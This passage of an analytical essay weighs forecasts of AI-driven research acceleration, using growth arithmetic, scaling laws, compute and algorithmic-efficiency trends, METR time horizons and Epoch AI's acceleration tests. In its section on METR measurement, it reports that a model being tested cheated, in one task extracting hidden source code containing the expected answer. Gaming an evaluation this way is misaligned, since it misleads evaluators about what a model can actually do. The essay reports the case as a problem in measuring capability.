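| −2 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 8% |
| −1 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.16 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 72% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 5 | 6.04 | 202% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 25 | 26.1 | 332% |
| 3 | 1.12 | 125 | 126 | 384% |

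In this example, neither group speeds up its own growth or the other's. The jump from 8% to 384% comes entirely from adding a fast-growing quantity to a slow one. Growth then settles at fivefold a year, so this is accelerated growth in the sense that Thorstad's defender allowed. Adding the two columns assumes that AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. If some essential tasks still needed people, the total would stay much closer to the human column.

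To estimate how fast AI effort grows, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the yearly growth rates of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, and the number of chips used for inference, which means running finished models. More training compute and better algorithms produce models that need less computation to do the same work, so the same chips can run more copies. More inference chips increase the number of copies further.

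| | Rate in 2025 | Moderate scenario, coming decade | Conservative scenario, decade after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | 2.5x | no growth |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2x | 2.5x |
| Inference compute | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | about 12x | 5x |
| Total over ten years | | about 10^11 | about 10^7 |

Both scenarios exclude a software feedback loop. The moderate one assumes that training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on electric power and other supplies. It also assumes that efficiency keeps its historical relation to compute, improving about 5.4-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute. Four such increases improve efficiency by a factor of 835, which is rounded up to 1,000. The multiplication is correct, since 2.5 × 2 × 2.5 is 12.5, and growing 12.5-fold a year for ten years gives about 93 billion,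 close to the stated figure of 100 billion.

They estimate what this would mean for capability from past progress. GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely produce coherent answers. The moderate scenario adds a factor of ten million, and they think another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is fairly likely to produce models that outdo the best human researchers. At the scenario's fivefold yearly growth, a millionfold increase would take about eight and a half years. Expecting a future leap to resemble a past one is a judgement, and the web version of the paper adds a warning that scaling may bring "markedly less and less impressive results".

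A weak point in the multiplication is MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level. One of their footnotes implies that, for language models, halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. At that rate the moderate scenario yields about 30 million over the decade, some 3,000 times less than the headline figure. They defend their assumption by pointing out that the price of achieving a given score on the MMLU exam fell about 500-fold in under three years, but Genewein and colleagues caution that such price drops partly reflect competition between suppliers.

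Whether copies should count as researchers is also disputed. A commenter on the forum announcement of *rebooting the singularity* objected that two AI systems running in parallel are not like two new colleagues, because identical copies share the same ideas and blind spots. Someone replied with the example of a machine that duplicates a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and find new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Both could be right at different scales, and the forecast involves very large numbers of copies. On the other hand, MacAskill and Moorhouse probably understate the growth by treating gains that would make models smarter as if they only increased the number of models.

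### The threshold for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much research effort it would take to fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. They use a standard equation from growth economics, in which technology A grows at a rate of αS^λA^(−β), where S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, which they take as the normal pace.

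To make progress ten times as fast, effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once, then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by 29, so with the initial jump it rises about 620-fold, which is the source of their threshold of 600. That figure depends on the sudden jump at the start. If effort grows smoothly instead, the same equation requires it to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or some 2,700-fold over the decade.

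The conservative scenario easily exceeds either threshold. Growing fivefold each year for ten years is a 9.8-million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would bring more than three hundred years of progress at normal rates, though solving the equation for smooth growth gives about 280. Under a more pessimistic assumption about duplication, with λ at 0.5 and β adjusted to fit the same history, the decade would still bring about 220 years of progress.

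The paper's summary overstates one number by a factor of a thousand. It gives the growth in AI research capability in the decade after parity, even if compute scaling halts, as "ten billion-fold", but the paper's table has 10^7, which is ten million. Ten billion would need tenfold growth every year. The error is probably a slip, since the summary's figure for the aggressive scenario, a hundred trillion, does match the table. It makes the margin of safety look larger than it is. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments, and the conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of about 1,000, not a million.

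Physical constraints weaken this reply more than the margin suggests. Experiments need laboratories and materials, and some have to happen one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch a version of the equation in which physical inputs supply 30% of research and stay fixed, and the conservative scenario then brings about 170 years of progress. They also consider the possibility that extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for results. The ten-million-fold increase then raises the pace of progress about thirteenfold, even with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and they admit that their case "no longer seems clear". The pace reaches that level only at the end of the decade and averages about seven times normal over the ten years. That gives about seventy years of progress, and harder ideas would lower it further.

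### Who does the research after parity

The conservative scenario assumes there is no software feedback loop, but AI does nearly all the research in it. By the third year after parity, AI effort is more than a hundred times human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with about 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, most of them perhaps working on the next generation of AI. The scenario is recursive by the broad definition Ord uses, which covers AI that builds an entirely new system.

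The efficiency figures support the same conclusion. Before parity, progress in algorithms is linked to growth in training compute. After parity, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year even though training compute stops growing, which would end efficiency gains if the earlier link still held. That is faster than the twofold rate in the moderate scenario, where training compute is still growing. The obvious candidate for the cause is the enormous new supply of AI researchers.

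The scenario can be read as a weak feedback loop. Research effort grows fivefold a year while efficiency grows 2.5-fold, so each doubling of effort yields a little over half a doubling of efficiency. If AI research receives a constant share of the effort, r, as Chan and colleagues define it, is about 0.57. A loop this weak would run down on its own, but it keeps going in the scenario because companies double the supply of inference chips every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse exclude only an accelerating loop from the scenario, and they give such a loop roughly even odds.

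A strictly non-recursive version would have to remove the efficiency gains that AI finds for itself. If nobody found any such gains, AI research effort would grow only as fast as inference compute, which doubles every year and so grows about 1,000-fold in a decade. The equation then gives roughly 80 years of progress in ten, or fewer than 50 with physical inputs fixed. Human researchers would still find some improvements, so the figure for a world without a loop lies between these results and those of the conservative scenario. Progress at five to eight times the normal pace would still be extraordinary, but it would fall short of the paper's headline claim of a century of progress in a decade.

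The moderate scenario is better evidence for the scaling reply, because its gains follow from spending and from the historical rate of improvement in methods. It describes how AI could reach parity without a self-improvement loop. After parity, however, the scenario depends on AI doing AI research. To avoid that dependence, a defender has to argue that systems at or below parity are already dangerous, or that ordinary chip purchases after parity are enough.

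### Slow institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer separate support for the claim that safeguards will lag, arguing that human thought and official schedules don't speed up when technology does. If the last century's technical change had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a far riskier course. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice.

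These examples are evidence that institutions lag behind fast technology, whatever makes it fast. They are weaker evidence about safeguards on AI itself, because developers can test and restrict a model without waiting for a legislature, and AI could speed up some safety research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but not to remove the delay. They also stop well short of the reply's conclusion. Their list of dangers includes AI takeover, bioweapons and seizures of power by people, but they give no overall probability of catastrophe. They deny that faster progress must be worse than normal progress, and note that the last century left the world richer and freer despite its disasters.

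## What drove AI progress from 2019 to 2025

MacAskill and Moorhouse built their forecast by multiplying the growth rates of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference chips during the years when OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The scaling reply relies on this record to show that the inputs grew fast and that their growth made the models better. The speed of that growth is fairly easy to document. The case that it made the models better starts with a regularity in how language models learn.

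### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. The model's loss is the average over a long test text, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

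Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss follows a power law in training compute, provided the developer picks a sensible model size for the budget:

L = a × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and a is a constant. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Increasing compute a hundredfold cuts the loss by 21%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Thorstad refers to this pattern when he cites scaling laws to argue against an intelligence explosion.

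In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The 2020 paper had implied that developers should put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann's team found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Their demonstration was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It beat a 280-billion-parameter predecessor that had used about the same compute, because it had learned from nearly five times as much text. Their formula also has a floor:

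L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 term is the error that would remain at any scale, because text is not fully predictable. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute would multiply N and D by about 3.2 each.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
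| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Error no scaling removes | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited model size | 0.0835 | 0.0564 |
| Error from limited data | 0.1632 | 0.1182 |
| Total loss | 1.9367 | 1.8646 |

The total loss falls by less than 4%, although the part above the floor falls by 29%. The 2020 law predicts a bigger fall mainly because it has no floor.

Researchers have since corrected the details of the Chinchilla scaling law but kept its general form. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted Hoffmann's data and got different constants. It also pointed out that error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training experiments, when Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. Developers have also stopped aiming for the cheapest training run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on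 about 15 trillion tokens, or some 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. This takes more compute than necessary to reach a given loss, but a smaller model is cheaper to run.

These formulas predict loss, and the link from loss to ability rests on experience. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the methods developers add after pretraining mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. In an OpenAI discussion of GPT-4.5, excerpted and annotated in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a speaker likewise says that lower test loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), responded to OpenAI's loss figures that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which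 loss. So a forecaster can estimate the loss that ten times the compute will produce, but not whether a model with that loss will be able to find security flaws, which is the kind of ability premise 2 of the scaling reply is about.

### How fast each input grew

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute, cost and performance of AI models, produced most of the growth rates used in this debate, including MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a longer-run estimate, in which raw compute rose by seven orders of magnitude in ten years (fivefold a year) and better algorithms contributed a little more than four (about 2.5-fold a year). On this estimate, hardware supplied nearly two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

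Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than compute because nobody can count it directly. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

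*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures efficiency by what models can do instead of by their loss. It compares the best models with Llama models of different sizes, which show how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. For the first Llama family, multiplying compute by about 2.7 adds 0.18 to a model's capability score, while a year of better methods adds 0.30 at fixed compute. A year of better methods is therefore worth roughly a fivefold increase in compute. The second Llama family gives about fourfold. The uncertainty is very large, with intervals of 2 to 10 for the first family and 1 to 10 for the second, where a value of 1 would mean that better methods contributed almost nothing.

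A comparison of two well-documented models suggests that training data grew roughly 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion in 2024. Multiplying this rate into the total would double-count it, because the training-compute figure already includes the compute needed to process the extra tokens. The mix of data also matters. Raschka expects part of the future gain to come from unglamorous choices such as how much code to include.

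The table leaves out reinforcement learning, for which there is less public information. OpenAI said that o3 used about ten times the training compute of o1, which it had released four months earlier, but one comparison between two models isn't enough to establish a yearly growth rate.

| Input | Estimated growth per year | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | Long-run figure is similar, about 5x |
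| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | Estimates run from 2.5x to 5x, with intervals as wide as 1x to 10x |
| Training text | about 2.7x | Two models only, and overlaps with compute |
| Inference chips | 2.5x | Rate in 2025 |

### Whether better methods need more compute

Multiplying 4.5 by 3 to get the growth of effective compute assumes that growth in compute and improvement in methods are independent. If researchers find or benefit from better methods only because their compute budgets keep growing, a freeze on compute would also slow the improvement in methods.

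*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts improvements in language modelling by whether they help at any scale or mainly at a large one. It finds examples of both, but the ones with the greatest impact tend to depend on compute. Many of these concern attention, the step in which a model relates every token in a text to every other. Doubling the length of the text quadruples that work, so a method that skips some of the comparisons saves more on longer texts, and developers with large budgets gain the most from it. The study covers a small selection of algorithms in one field, where attention has been a popular topic, so the pattern may partly reflect which improvements the researchers chose to examine.

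*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. The researchers removed important innovations from language models one at a time, compared how different architectures improve with scale, and analysed how the best balance between model size and data changes. Under their assumptions, the innovations they studied account for 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstructed at 2023 levels of compute. Some of those gains grow with scale, so sustaining them requires continued investment in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lacked the data to test for this effect, and its figures assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on which older algorithm is the baseline.

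If that is right, the usual estimate that methods improve threefold a year applies to a period when budgets were growing fast. Human researchers would probably improve methods more slowly if training compute stopped growing, as it does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario.

Anthropic's evidence can be reconciled with this, because a company can need few chips for the final training run and many to discover how to do it. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability. McCandlish, who also moved to Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier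 without exceeding that size in any single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

### The turn to reasoning models

For most of the period, models usually improved through more or better pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed with R1 in January 2025, and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software (the "harness") lets the model apply it.

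Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

DeepSeek provides an unusually clean example of the effect because it published its methods. It built R1 on the same base model as V3, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. At the non-reasoning rate, that 6.6-point gain would have taken more than a year.

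### GPT-4o and o3

The most widely repeated comparison of loss with capability scores covers two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from May 2024 and o3 from April 2025. OpenAI published the loss figures for both, but Anthropic made the comparison. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. He points out that the reinforcement learning done after pretraining does not affect this loss, so a limit on loss alone could miss much of what makes a model capable.

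*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's scores for GPT-4o and o3 as 127 and 149. These scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and differ slightly from Epoch AI's own. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
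| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the figure for o3 is practically the same. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 higher on Epoch AI's. Even if GPT-4o were at the top of its 90% interval on Epoch AI's index and o3 at the bottom of its own, they would still be more than 14 points apart. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller rise in scores without a lower loss. 机器之心 lists three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, that each have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

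Reinforcement learning may not account for all 22 points, because the comparison captures the effect of everything after pretraining, including other kinds of further training and the extra compute that a reasoning model uses while it answers. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes reasoning models as modified versions of base models such as GPT-4o, but this is a best guess, because OpenAI keeps secret which models it built from which. The nearly identical losses suggest that o3 was built on the same base model as GPT-4o or one very close to it.

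Models can perform much better when they use more compute to answer. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI-1 test of abstract visual puzzles, as reporting that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Most of o3's improvement over GPT-4o appeared at the lower compute level, and the 172-fold increase roughly halved the remaining errors. The comparison with GPT-4o is imperfect because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the test's public practice puzzles.

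OpenAI made GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining. According to Lockwood's notes, the company's convention is that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number would be about tenfold. GPT-4.5's loss was 3% lower than GPT-4o's and its ECI score about 9 points higher, so larger pretraining runs still improved models. But o3 gained about twice as many points with almost no change in loss. GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI putting its effort into later training on a smaller model.

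### How much pretraining contributed

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. OpenAI's loss did fall slowly in these years, by about 0.022 (roughly 2.5%) a year according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The decline became much steeper in early 2026.

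The chart may understate what pretraining achieved. A company can use better methods to make a cheaper model with the same loss, and the chart wouldn't show this progress. OpenAI also changed the way it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the blog raises the possibility that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected figure would make the newer models look worse than they were. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is less likely to be affected by the tokenizer change, since neither model predates it.

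Ivanov gives a more systematic estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, to the loss of their base models and their release dates. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The frontier of open models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) came from something other than a lower loss. The result barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code. He doubts that it carries over directly to the leading companies' closed models. Part of the gain might also come from open developers learning from the outputs of stronger closed models, which his method would count as progress over time.

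Reinforcement learning provides much less information per token than pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that each token of ordinary text can give a model at most about 16 bits of information, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. A pass or fail on a finished attempt provides at most one bit, and the attempt may run to thousands of tokens. That bit can be worth far more than an average bit from pretraining, because it concerns whether a method worked and not which synonym an author preferred, but collecting such bits takes a lot of compute. The gains also seem to follow a familiar log-linear curve, in which test scores rise by a similar amount each time training is multiplied by a given factor. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training system for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to sustain such "log-linear climbs" over thousands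 of steps.

### Money, chips and people

Training and inference compute grew partly because companies spent more on it. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Compute grew about twice as fast, so the rest of the growth must have come from chips that did more per dollar. Growth in compute could slow if investors lose patience, or if chip factories and power supplies can't expand quickly enough.

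Better algorithms and the method for training reasoning models came mainly from human researchers. This kind of progress can slow when ideas become harder to find, as Thorstad expects, or when companies can't hire enough good people. It can also jump, as it did in late 2024. More money helps here too by paying for salaries and experiments, but it can't guarantee a new training method.

Researchers first had to figure out how to make reinforcement learning work on language models, and companies then paid for many rounds of training. OpenAI could move from o1 to o3 in four months partly because it had spent little on reinforcement learning at first and could spend much more. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long.

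When compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods add a threefold gain, effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months. The same increase would take about 18 months from compute growth alone and about 25 months from better methods alone. The 25-month figure is probably too short, because researchers would have to find those methods without the growing budgets for experiments and large training runs that they had between 2019 and 2025.

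## How fast capability itself has grown

The second premise of the scaling reply is that growing inputs keep producing more capable systems. Hardly anyone denies that models improved as effective compute grew, but there is dispute about how much. Thorstad objects that even exponential growth in computing brings only steady, modest gains.

### What ten times the computing power has bought

Thorstad takes his evidence from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, in which Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of how well computers performed in five fields and how much computing power they used.

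| Field | Gain that came with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | Three-day forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of how well a simulation matches the real molecule |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more drilling successes |

Each tenfold increase in computing power brought a fixed gain, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. Chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year between 1957 and 2019, and gained about 38 Elo points a year. BP's success rate at a fixed level of computing fell by 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out, so added computing had to offset that decline before it could raise the rate.

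The chess results look different when measured by the odds of winning, as Ord prefers. A lead of D Elo points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so 242 points multiplies a program's odds against any given opponent by about four. Measured this way, the chess data fit a power law, with odds growing roughly as computing power to the exponent 0.6, although Thompson and colleagues contrast their finding with the power laws that economists usually assume. The weather and protein-folding measures can't be converted in the same way. Forecast error can't fall below zero and a protein-folding score can't exceed 100, so gains on those scales have to run out eventually.

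Computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings in this analysis, leaving 12% for better algorithms and everything else. This probably overstates hardware's share, because hardware and algorithms improved together and their effects are hard to separate statistically. The same paper mentions a study finding that a modern chess program, running on one ordinary computer from 1994, would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov years before IBM's Deep Blue did with vastly more computing power. Hardware alone may therefore have added fewer than 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power. This supports Thorstad's case about hardware, but the scaling reply also counts better methods as an input.

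### How METR measures a time horizon

Language models have no single opponent to beat, so their ability has to be measured another way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR thought length was a useful measure because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out single steps.

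The measurement works as follows:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that checks the result. The version in use until late 2026 had 228 tasks.
2. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It had no reliable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value for those.
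3. An AI agent with software tools attempts each task, usually six times. Staff check the runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

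In the fourth step's curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a two-hour task, 1 to 2 on a four-hour task and 4 to 1 on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. The AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

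### From seven months to under four

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the recent trend was much steeper, usually summarized as a doubling every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of 20 November 2026 that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

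| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3x |
| 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | 8x |
| 2025 only | about 3 months | 16x |
| Trend in the November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10x |

A rough check supports the last row. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to a 40-hour week takes 4.1 doublings, which happened in at most 15 and a half months, or under four months each. At the old pace they would have taken 29 months.

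These rates bear on Thorstad's objection. At the 2025 rates, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. A horizon that grows 3.3-fold a year grows slightly slower than the square root of effective compute, and one that grows tenfold almost keeps pace with effective compute itself. So exponential growth in inputs has produced exponential growth in capability as METR measures it.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to include uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one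 bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Cheating has become a larger problem than timing in measuring capability. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs, so a precise figure for this model would mean little.

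There are also signs of further acceleration at Anthropic. Scores on its internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for the underlying speed-up in capabilities. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

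### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A steeper line through recent points could be luck or a matter of where someone starts the line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for this by asking which curves would have predicted later models. It uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
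- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. From slowest to fastest growth, they were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, a line that steepens logarithmically, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The curves were fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, so a straight line means the horizons themselves grew exponentially, and an exponential curve means they grew faster than that.

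Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest four or five models, measured the curve's error in predicting later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the error over the following six months, which penalizes flexible curves that fit past data closely but predict poorly. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

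Progress since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate. The acceleration is therefore not evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

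Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. Because the three measures share this bias, they are weaker evidence about general capability than three measures from unrelated fields would be.

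### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, rises fastest at an inflection point and then levels off. Their fit put the inflection on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a sigmoid fit put it far in the future.

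METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing GPT-2's horizon by a factor of two counts as much as missing GPT-5's by a factor of two. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves, so its shape depends mostly on the last few models, and early models such as GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, hardly matter. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the methods minimise different errors. METR objects that the left side of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

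Their more interesting proposal explains why growth might look exponential without being so. They treat a model's horizon as the product of a base ability, from pretraining and ordinary further training, and a boost from reasoning, with each following its own sigmoid. They prove that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first, then by a shrinking percentage, and flattens after the last inflection. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection in November 2024, and the reasoning boost would pass its own in June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

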